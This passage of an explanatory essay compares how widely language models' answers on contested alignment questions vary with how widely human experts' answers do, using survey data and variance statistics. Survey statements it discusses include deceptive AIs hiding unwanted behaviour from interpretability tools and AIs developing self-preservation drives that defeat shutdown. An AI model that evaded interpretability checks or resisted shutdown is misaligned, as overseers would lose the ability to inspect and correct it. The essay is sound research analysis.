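# Comparing the spread of AI opinions with expert disagreement on AI alignment

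## What the two spreads are and why they are compared

AI alignment is research on how to make artificial intelligence systems do what their builders and users intend, even as the systems become more capable than the people supervising them. Alignment researchers disagree about many questions, including how dangerous advanced AI is and which safety methods will keep working. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can answer the same questions. The spread of the researchers' answers, or of the models' answers, is how much those answers differ from one another, whatever their average.

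One statement in *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that works on building compassion into AI systems, is that "deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviours from mechanistic interpretability tools", for example by encoding the behaviour in several places at once. These tools let researchers inspect a model's internal computations instead of relying on what it writes. The statement is a crux, a contested question whose answer would change what a person believes or does about alignment. Here, the answer could affect whether someone plans to use the tools to check a model before release or works on something else.

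In CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, a 14-member research panel rated the statement on an 11-point scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). Their answers fell on both sides of zero and averaged near neutral. To measure the spread for models, a researcher would send the same statement to one model a hundred times, then do the same with models from other developers. The models' answers might vary as widely as the panel's, or they might cluster at +2 and +3, with every model mildly agreeing.

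### How a model comes to give different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Asking the same question twice can therefore produce different answers. How often that happens depends partly on temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw.

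An instance, or run, is a single call to a model, with no memory of other calls. The model is the fixed set of numbers, called weights, that all its instances share. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a lineage of training data and methods. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 belong to the same family.

Language models are trained in two broad stages. The first produces a base model by training on an enormous body of text, and this model continues a passage as its likely author might have. The second, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Either stage can shape a model's answers to contested questions, because the text contains many people's views and post-training can favour some of them over others.

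### Disagreement, uncertainty and matching averages

Suppose five respondents put the probability of some disaster at 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 12%, and another five put it at 0%, 1%, 2%, 7% and 40%. Both groups average 10%, but the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, is 1.4 percentage points in the first group and 15 in the second. Reporting only that the two groups "agree on 10%" would hide how much more the members of the second group disagree with each other. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a similar contrast on a question about extinction, where the answers of 241 models clustered around 10% while those of AI researchers ranged from 0% to 100%.

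The spread can also be small when every respondent is uncertain. If ten respondents each give the interpretability statement a probability of 50%, they agree completely, though none of them knows whether it is true. If five are instead certain that it is true and five are certain that it is false, the average is still 50%, but their disagreement is as large as it can be.

For yes-or-no questions the arithmetic is exact. Write p for one respondent's stated probability and m for the group's average. Then:

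m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The quantity p(1 − p) measures a respondent's own uncertainty, and is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The variance of p (the square of the standard deviation) measures disagreement between respondents. Adding the average of p(1 − p) to the variance gives 0.25 + 0 for the ten doubters, who all answer 50%, and 0 + 0.25 for the divided ten, half of whom answer 0% and half 100%. The average answer determines this sum, but not how much of it comes from uncertainty and how much from disagreement. Even if every respondent answers 10%, each is still uncertain, with p(1 − p) equal to 0.09.

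Economists faced this problem decades ago with forecasts of growth and inflation. In *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, Zarnowitz and Lambros (1983) objected to the practice of measuring uncertainty by the spread of published forecasts. They defined consensus as the closeness of different forecasters' single best guesses, and uncertainty as the width of the probability distribution that each forecaster holds over the possible outcomes. Forecasters can be confident or unsure whether or not they agree with each other.

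Zarnowitz and Lambros could test this because a quarterly survey of American forecasters asked for both a best guess and the chances, out of 100, that growth or inflation would land in each one-point band. For example, a forecaster might put 15 on growth of 11 to 12%, 35 on 10 to 11%, 40 on 9 to 10% and 10 on 8 to 9%, which implies a best guess near 10% with real doubt on either side. They matched more than 3,300 such distributions from 1969 to 1981 to the same people's best guesses. The spread of best guesses across forecasters was generally narrower than the typical forecaster's own distribution, especially at short horizons. For growth three or four quarters out, the gap was small and irregular. Anyone who saw only the best guesses would usually have overestimated how sure the forecasters were.

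Zarnowitz and Lambros also noted that best guesses can cluster because forecasters use the same public figures and well-known methods, and hear one another's predictions. "Agreement" is therefore a safer word than "consensus" for a tight cluster of answers, which can form without everyone having weighed the evidence afresh. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which agents track a changing quantity. If all their information ages together, their estimates drift toward the same long-run average while each agent's real uncertainty rises. Language models trained on the same ageing text could be in a similar position, though this is an extrapolation from an economic model, not a finding about language models.

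An analyst can ask one AI model the same question under several differently framed prompts and treat the replies as a panel. Machine learning researchers get useful estimates of uncertainty from ensembles, which are sets of separately trained networks. But *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) points out that those results do not establish that several prompts to one model behave like separately trained networks.

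Surveys of people have a similar difficulty. CaML's instructions to its community voters equated percentage agreement with credence, the probability a person gives to a claim. But CaML concedes that it cannot tell whether a respondent who chose the middle of the scale was well informed or had no idea. A single number per respondent cannot distinguish these cases. Kauk's models each gave a 90% interval along with their estimate, which helps.

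### Why it matters how many views there are

AI labs have begun to run many copies of one model as researchers, including on alignment. Whether a hundred copies are equivalent to a hundred researchers depends on how much the copies differ from one another.

If thirty out of a hundred human researchers think that interpretability tools will not withstand a deceptive AI, some of those thirty will probably work on alternatives, which gives the field a head start if the majority turns out to be wrong. A hundred copies of a model that gives the tools a 70% chance of holding have, in one sense, the same overall belief. But if each copy works on whatever it rates most likely to succeed, they all pick interpretability and nobody works on the alternatives. Adding more copies doesn't help, because each copy is uncertain but none disagrees with the others. Instructing the copies to work on different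 approaches could fix this, provided someone notices the need for it.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes a similar case in practice. Researchers set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on how a strong model can learn well from a weaker teacher, a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. The copies reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work. Each copy had started from a different and deliberately vague suggestion. Without these suggestions, the copies "all quickly settled on similar ideas" and made much less progress, although they still scored almost three times as high as the humans.

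An August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), seems to point the other way. Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 in parallel on each of ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief). They sorted every method the copies proposed into families and tracked variety with Shannon entropy, which is zero when all the proposals come from one family and rises as they spread evenly over many. Variety stayed roughly flat, with a slight decline, while the scores kept rising, and how broadly the copies explored did not correlate with how well they did. Starting a run from a human researcher's idea did not improve the results either.

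This weakens the case for variety, but only for tasks that give feedback after each attempt. The copies got a benchmark score every time, so they could drop bad ideas and try others. Chen and colleagues also did not push some groups of copies apart and leave others alone, which Anthropic in effect did, so their result doesn't show whether deliberate variety would have raised the scores. Neither experiment measured what the copies would answer on an open question, such as whether interpretability will withstand deception, which no benchmark can score, at least not in time to be useful.

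*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is mainly concerned with open questions of that sort. It examines a plan in which many instances of one agent work with people to research how to align the agent's successor. Somebody then has to combine the findings into one estimate of whether the successor is safe. Ten findings that all point to safety are strong evidence if they are independent, but they may be worth little more than one if they rest on a shared assumption, so whoever combines them has to know which is the case. The paper argues that shared weights, data and training processes may make AI research more correlated than human research. It also lists judging whether a body of research is broad enough among the tasks that people find hard to check.

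The claim about correlation rests on argument, and no measurements support it yet. One fairly easy way to start testing it is to collect models' answers to open alignment questions and compare their spread with that of human experts' answers. This test is indirect because a model's survey answers may not match how it would behave as a researcher.

### Where the method came from

The usual way to compare the distribution of a model's answers with that of human answers comes from research on public opinion. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls in the United States, on subjects from guns to religion. They recorded each model's probability for each answer letter as the next token, rather than collecting written answers. They then excluded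 refusals and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to one. This gave them an opinion distribution for each model, which they could compare with the shares of Americans who had chosen each option.

Santurkar and colleagues scored the match between human and model answers using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how much probability moves and how far it moves along the scale. Suppose every human picks "a great deal" on a four-option scale that ends in "not at all". A model that puts all its probability on "a fair amount" is one step away, and one that puts it all on "not at all" is three steps away. The score is 1 minus the distance divided by the largest possible distance, so the first model gets 0.67 and the second gets 0. They also called this score "alignment", in a narrower sense than the word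 has in the field of AI alignment.

On most topics, the models agreed with the US public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. More recent models with post-training on human feedback matched the public less well than base models did. For one of them, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, this was largely because its answers had too little spread. It typically put more than 0.99 of its probability on a single option, even on questions where people within one party differ. When the researchers sharpened each political group's answers toward its most common one, the model's answers resembled the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. Comparing only the most common answers would have made the model look highly representative of Democrats. These models are long out of date, so the figures do not carry over to current ones, but comparing only the most common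 answers can still hide a difference in spread.

Santurkar and colleagues did not take models to have opinions of their own, only to reflect those of the people who helped make them. They also treated their questions as having no correct answer, so they could count a missing range of views as a failure to represent people. Alignment questions often do have a correct answer. Whether deceptive AIs can hide from interpretability tools, for example, is a factual matter, even if nobody can settle it today. If models nearly all give the same answer where experts are split, they may have picked up on something that the evidence favours, or the same text and similar training may have led them to that answer whether or not it is right.

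## How far human experts disagree about alignment

Close agreement among AI models is only remarkable if experts really disagree, and how much experts appear to disagree depends on who answers and how the question is worded. Most of the data comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI that has surveyed researchers who publish at leading machine-learning venues since 2016. Few of these researchers specialise in alignment, and the surveys that reach alignment specialists are much smaller.

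### Machine-learning researchers on extinction

In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published in the previous year at six venues, including the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. About 15% of them, or 2,778 people, took part in the survey. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

All participants considered the long-run effect on humanity of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Nearly all also answered one of three more direct questions, each about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

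| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome, assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

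Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so a consistent person cannot give the second row a higher probability than the first. But the group asked the second question gave higher answers. Chance could explain some of the four-point gap between two random groups, but the first group should have given the higher answers. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

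The "extremely bad" question has a similar problem. It covers extinction and other disasters, and it assumes that the machines exist, so its answers should be at least as high as those to the first direct question. But its mean was 9%, while the mean for the first direct question was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question. This may be because people give the worst outcome a lower probability when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes than when they are asked only about extinction.

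AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods defends the extinction result on the grounds that four differently worded questions all got medians of 5% or 10%. That is a fair defence of the median, but it doesn't do much to support the spread. The median is barely affected by how many people gave very high answers, and those answers made the mean more than three times the median.

Wording had a larger effect on questions about timing. Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. For every *occupation*, it reached 50% in 2116. The two questions differed in other ways too. For example, only the first included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science. But an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a gap of nearly 70 years is hard to explain by what the words mean. Even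 for the same event, the 50% point was 17 years away among people who named a year for a given probability, and 34 years away among those who named a probability for a given year.

### The later wave and the pull of round numbers

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the project sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the first direct question was now 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three direct questions, which 1,489 people answered, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

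The median doubled from 5% to 10% in 14 months, but the answers as a whole changed much less. If we pool the three direct questions from 2023 in the same way, about 47% of people answered 10% or more, compared with 51% in the later wave. The mean rose by only two points. The median jumped because people favour round numbers. If many answer exactly 5% and many answer exactly 10%, a shift of a few percent of the group can move the median from one to the other.

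Because people often answer in round numbers, it also matters whether a reported share includes those who answered exactly 10%. Grace and colleagues describe the 2023 shares in one place as people who gave "at least" 10% and in another as people who gave more than 10%. For the question about losing control, only "at least" can be right, because the median answer was 10% and would have been higher if 51% of people had answered above 10%. A comparison with a model's answers is therefore more reliable if it uses the full list of human answers rather than a single cut-off.

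### Questions closer to alignment

The extinction question is about the final outcome, so people can agree on it while disagreeing about every step along the way. Grace and colleagues also asked about some of those steps.

Asked whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, 26% of respondents thought this very unlikely, 35% unlikely, 20% about even, 15% likely and 5% very likely. Opinion on the pace of progress was more evenly divided. When asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The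 questions differed, so the two results cannot show how far opinion has moved.

Grace and colleagues also gave respondents a summary of an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", which is close to a definition of the alignment problem. Of the respondents, 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems, so the importance ratings alone would overstate their agreement with alignment researchers.

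Answers to one question in AI Impacts' 2016 survey wave were spread almost as widely as they can be without forming two opposed camps. The wave had 352 respondents, and the question asked how likely it was that an "intelligence explosion" argument was broadly correct. The argument was that AI systems doing nearly all research would speed up progress more than tenfold within five years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) divides the answers into five equal bands of likelihood, with shares of 12%, 17%, 21%, 24% and 26% from most to least likely. In 2023 the median answer was "even chance".

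Individual forecasts of when machines will outperform humans at every task range very widely, but few researchers seem to feel they disagree a lot with their peers. In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that 671 people rated how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher on this question. Only 10% chose "a lot", and 44% chose "not much".

### Two camps, or one long scale

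The AI Impacts surveys measure the size of the disagreement but reveal little about its causes. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) investigates those causes. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, along with PhD students, some personal contacts and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship, and 111 responded.

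They rated nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field drew the statements from 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers, using the language model Claude to pull out the main objections to worrying about AI. The table gives five of the statements.

| Statement | Agree | Standard deviation | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
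| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.31 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.19 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.32 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 1.03 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 1.13 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

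AGI is artificial general intelligence, which Field defined for respondents as AI that does science and engineering research better than the best human scientists. The answers on turning AIs off varied almost as much as if people had spread evenly over the five options, which would give a standard deviation of 1.4. The statement that researchers should be concerned drew the most agreement, but answers on whether self-preservation drives will emerge varied less.

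Field concludes that experts fall into two worldviews. Those who see AI as a controllable tool tend to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off and that the risks are overstated. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect drives for self-preservation and control to emerge, and want more caution. Field's evidence is that experts' answers to some statements correlate with their answers to others. This supports the idea that people who hold one of these beliefs tend to hold the related ones, but it doesn't establish that there are two camps. The same correlations would appear if experts were spread along a single scale from relaxed to worried, with most in the middle. Establishing two camps would require counting the experts at each point on that scale and finding a gap between two groups.

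Field also found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. Similarly, 58% knew at most the name of scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

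*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes an earlier survey in which machine-learning researchers rated themselves moderately familiar with AI safety. That survey described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, so a researcher can know that work well and still not recognise the arguments that alignment specialists use.

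Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature rather than rejecting it. But the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI risk. Field also had a partial test of the explanation. Each respondent read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article, and views barely moved whichever passage people read. A few minutes of reading doesn't amount to knowing a literature, but if unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have changed views a little more.

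In the 2023 survey, 55% of the machine-learning researchers asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research, though they may have had the general public in mind. Either way, both sides can attribute the spread of opinion to other people's ignorance, and neither survey can settle who is right.

The safety researchers in the table differ strikingly from everyone else, but all nine of their averages are whole numbers divided by seven, which implies that there were only seven of them. Most of the safety researchers Field contacted came through one fellowship, so they may have had similar reading and training.

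### A panel of fourteen and a larger crowd

CaML asked more specific questions in its 2026 polls. Its 14-member panel answered 14 of them in private, and readers of the Effective Altruism Forum then answered the same 14 and one more. The readers cast 1,444 votes across the 15 polls, an average of 96 per poll, so the number of voters was far below 1,444.

In the community, 84% agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. The panel's mean was +0.4 on the scale from −5 to +5, with a standard deviation of 2.6. Answers scattered evenly over all eleven points would have a standard deviation of about 3.2. With only 14 people, the panel's mean is uncertain by about 0.7 points in either direction, so it is compatible with a slight lean either way. The panel does show that people who have thought about the subject can differ widely on a question where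 a larger group mostly agrees.

The panel split most on whether, at the margin, work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) is more important than work on existential risks. The standard deviation of its answers was 3.2, about what answers spread evenly across the scale would give. The panel's mean was +1.2 and the community's was −1.2. The community split most on whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering, with a standard deviation of 3.1. The community agreed most on the question that only it answered, whether compassion should be among the traits that alignment promotes. On that question, 89% agreed, and the standard deviation was 1.9.

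Howie Lempel, a commenter on the post, objected that the panel was a poor sample of alignment researchers. By his count, about five of the 14 mainly study animal welfare or digital sentience, another focuses on astronomical suffering (s-risks), and at least one more is unusually focused on suffering. He doubted that anyone would say nearly half of the field's core researchers have these focuses. CaML accepted the point and had already warned that the panel might not be representative on non-humans and s-risks.

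The objection seriously weakens the s-risk poll, because the panel's make-up could easily explain why it leaned the opposite way from the community. It matters less for interpretability, since caring about animals is no obvious reason to trust or distrust the tools. But few of the 14 panellists are likely to specialise in interpretability, so the panel's doubts may not be shared by the people who know the tools best. The community has its own slant, because people could vote only on the Effective Altruism Forum, although CaML also advertised the polls elsewhere.

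### What a human spread contains besides disagreement

Some of the panel's disagreement about interpretability tools may have come from members picturing different circumstances, rather than from different views of the tools. One member thought that AIs could evade the tools only under strong training pressure, or if they had a lot of influence over how their successors were trained. Another said that the answer depended on specifics. Two people who agreed about how the tools work could still give different ratings if one pictured a careful lab and the other a careless one.

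Some of the disagreement also comes from people interpreting single words differently. Those who agreed that AI safety neglects non-human suffering tended to mean neglect relative to the moral stakes. Those who disagreed tended to compare the field with ordinary people, who give the subject much less attention. Both views can be true. CaML's respondents also interpreted "suffering", "consciousness" and "post-AGI" in different ways. Better definitions would reduce this part of the spread even if nobody changed their mind.

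Neutral answers are ambiguous, since a middle rating can reflect either a considered view or no view at all. The 2023 question on long-run outcomes is more informative because each respondent divided 100% among five possibilities. Of the respondents, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Much of the uncertainty therefore lies within individual researchers.

Some answers are probably mistakes. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half as much computing power, funding or other inputs. They received many more answers of exactly 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspected that some people had misunderstood the question. Extreme answers like these raise the standard deviation the most.

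Other answers are hard to reconcile with one another. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi discusses the median respondent's estimate of a 10% chance that AI "vastly better" than humans at all professions would exist within two years of machines outperforming people at every task. He thought this made no sense, because machines that already did everything better, and by very different means, would become vastly better almost at once. A respondent could reply that AI can be better than humans without being vastly better. But when thousands of busy people fill in a long questionnaire, some will not check their answers against one another, so the spread of opinion includes some inconsistent answers.

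In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Müller (2025) reproduce their letter inviting the field's 100 most cited researchers to a survey in 2012 and 2013. They wrote that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". Response rates in the later surveys were far below that, at about 15% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. Field also estimates a response rate of 10%.

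Low response rates bias a survey most when people's opinions affect whether they take part. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by paying participants and revealing little about the subject in the invitation. They found that most groups had responded at similar rates. Only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, which suggests that enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. But most answers therefore came from people who had not thought about the subject at length, and those who had thought more gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum discussion of the results, one commenter argued that non-response distorts comparisons between questions less than it distorts the level of any one answer. That seems right, as long as non-respondents would have ranked the questions in roughly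 the same order.

The way a survey collects answers also affects how much disagreement it finds. In all these surveys, people answered alone. In a Delphi study, experts see one another's anonymous reasoning and revise their ratings over several rounds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes one from MIT, published in June 2026, in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. They judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. That figure isn't comparable to the extinction figures, because "catastrophe" here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. But the procedure corrects some misreadings and exposes experts to arguments they may not have known, so any disagreement that remains after three rounds is more likely to be real. It can also pull people towards the majority. Separate runs of a model are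 more like the one-shot surveys, because no run sees another's answer.

### How the choice of experts changes the benchmark

Estimates of the probability of extinction can depend more on who is asked than on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues quote results from a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts of subject experts with those of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The table shows these results alongside answers from machine-learning authors and from an audience at a Harvard event on AI risk.

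| Population | Event | Median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Grace and colleagues |
| Nuclear and biorisk experts, 2022 | Same | 2% | Grace and colleagues |
| AI experts, 2022 | Same | 3% | Grace and colleagues |
| 15 general existential-risk experts, 2022 | Same | 4.75% | Grace and colleagues |
| Machine-learning authors, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no time limit | 5% | Grace and colleagues |
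| Machine-learning authors, 2024 | Same as 2023 | 10% | Portfolio |
| Harvard event audience, before the event | Nearly the same as 2023 | 40–60% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |

The events differ because the tournament left out disempowerment and stopped at 2100, both of which should lower its figures. But within the tournament everyone forecast the same event, and the AI experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters' median. IDM, citing the tournament, gives only one figure, a chance "near 3 per cent", which matches the AI experts and leaves out the superforecasters, who have the best forecasting record. In late spring 2026, the institute asked about another event, an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report on a Bloomberg article.

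The Harvard audience was not a panel of experts and had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk. Its mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among machine-learning authors who were asked almost the same question. Slightly different wording, answers in bands and two years of AI progress may have contributed to the gap, but the study's authors put self-selection first among their explanations. Alignment researchers are also self-selected, since people who think AI is harmless rarely go into the field. Their higher estimates may come from knowing more or from the beliefs that led them to alignment research, and a survey taken at one point in time can't separate the two.

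Surveys of published authors also miss some people who work closely with the most capable systems. According to Portfolio, the team that ran the 2024 survey thinks it under-represents researchers at frontier AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. A few such researchers have given personal estimates in interviews with Palisade Research, a non-profit. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, quotes Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% for human extinction, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not representative.

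So the benchmark for extinction can rest on more than a thousand answers to a single wording of the question, mostly from people outside alignment. For a narrower question, such as whether deceptive AIs can evade interpretability tools, it may rest on a panel of 14 or on about a hundred forum readers. The choice matters a great deal, because a model that answered +2 or +3 every time would look typical next to the forum readers, 84% of whom agreed, but far too uniform next to the panel.

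## What counts as one AI respondent, and how spread is measured

A survey of 14 researchers has 14 respondents, but the respondents in a survey of language models can be counted in several ways. Kauk analysed 3,210 answers on extinction risk from 649 combinations of a model and a reasoning setting (how long the model works on a problem before answering). These combinations covered 241 models from 33 developers. An analyst could use any of these four numbers as the sample size, and the choice affects both how precise the average looks and how much the respondents seem to disagree.

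### Runs, models and developers

A single run most resembles a person filling in a questionnaire. It is also the right unit for some purposes, such as predicting how much a hundred copies of one model would differ as researchers. But all runs of a model share the same weights, and at Kauk's prices another thousand would cost about ten dollars. Repeating runs is a bit like asking one person the same question a thousand times and wiping their memory in between. Treating such repeats as separate cases is pseudoreplication, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values in models' answers, describes as a key statistical error.

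Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, treats the model as the unit in any comparison of several models, so twenty runs averaged together count as one data point. This makes sense because each model results from its own training. But the number of models depends partly on how companies package their products. Kauk started from a catalogue of 452 entries and removed 108 before looking at any answers. Most of those removed were batch versions or second names for a model already on the list, and nine were routers, which pass each request to another model. Even after this cleaning, two sizes of one model count as two respondents, although they may have learned from nearly the same text.

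Counting developers avoids that problem, because a company with twenty models then counts once. A company's models usually share data, methods and a view of how an assistant should answer. But there are few developers, and averaging over a company's models hides any real differences between its older and newer ones. Also, if one company builds a model from another's published weights, the two models have different developers but share much of their training. Grouping by model family is better in such cases, provided the model's history is public.

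Philosophers disagree about what the individual would be if a language model had a mind. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) favours one model as it runs through one conversation. David Chalmers prefers the conversation itself, which can continue even if the service switches models halfway. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six framings of an AI "self", including the weights, the single instance and the lineage. A survey doesn't need to settle this question, because what counts as one respondent depends on the population its conclusion is about. If the conclusion is about how much today's models disagree, surveying another model adds information, but running the same model again adds very little.

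Suppose developer A has eight models that all answer +3 to the statement that deceptive AIs can hide from interpretability tools, and developer B has two models that both answer −3. Counting each model as one respondent gives an average of +1.8 and a standard deviation of 2.4. Counting each developer as one respondent gives an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. Running one of A's models a thousand times and counting each run would give an average of +3 and a standard deviation of 0.

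### Splitting an answer into parts

Instead of choosing one unit and discarding the others, an analyst can estimate how much variation arises at each level. For a single statement, the model is:

answer = grand mean + family + model within family + wording + interactions + run

Each term after the grand mean is a deviation that can be positive or negative. Suppose the grand mean is +1. A model's family tends to answer 1 point higher, and the model itself tends to answer 0.5 lower than its family. This wording raises every model's answer by 0.5 and this model's by a further 0.3, which is an interaction between model and wording. Random variation in this run lowers the answer by 0.3, so the answer is +2.

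The variance of the run term is the within-model variance. The family and model terms together give the between-model variance, and the wording term and its interactions give the prompt variance. If the terms are independent, their variances add up to the total variance. Their standard deviations don't add, so standard deviations of 3 and 4 combine to 5, not 7. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, add the standard deviations for run noise and wording to get a cautious upper limit on the total noise.

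A study can separate only the terms it varies. Kauk used one English wording. If that wording raised all the models' answers equally, it shifted the grand mean but did not affect the spread. If it raised only some models' answers, the effect looks like a difference between models. Studies that try many wordings but collect only one answer to each can mistake run noise for an effect of the wording, as *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out. If the equation leaves out interactions, the leftover variance mixes them with run noise. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) fits an equation of this kind and cautions against treating the leftover variance as run noise alone.

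The model term also means something different when an analyst pools several statements. A model that rates all 14 statements a point higher than other models do may just tend to agree. Disagreement about particular statements then appears in the interaction between model and statement. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found both patterns when three AI judges rated whether chatbot replies were safe. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and differences over particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. For alignment statements, the simplest approach is to fit the equation to each statement separately.

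### The intraclass correlation and the effective number

The intraclass correlation (ICC), written ρ, is the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between respondents. When models are the respondents and everyone sees the same wording:

ρ = between-model variance / (between-model variance + within-model variance)

Kauk's models had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.54 for single runs. Slightly more than half the variance therefore came from stable differences between combinations of model and reasoning setting, and the rest came from variation between runs of the same combination.

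The ICC determines how much repeated runs are worth. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) has a short derivation. Take n answers that each have variance V, where every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of n variances of size V and n(n − 1) covariances of size ρV. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their mean:

V × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The mean of k independent answers has variance V/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number:

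effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

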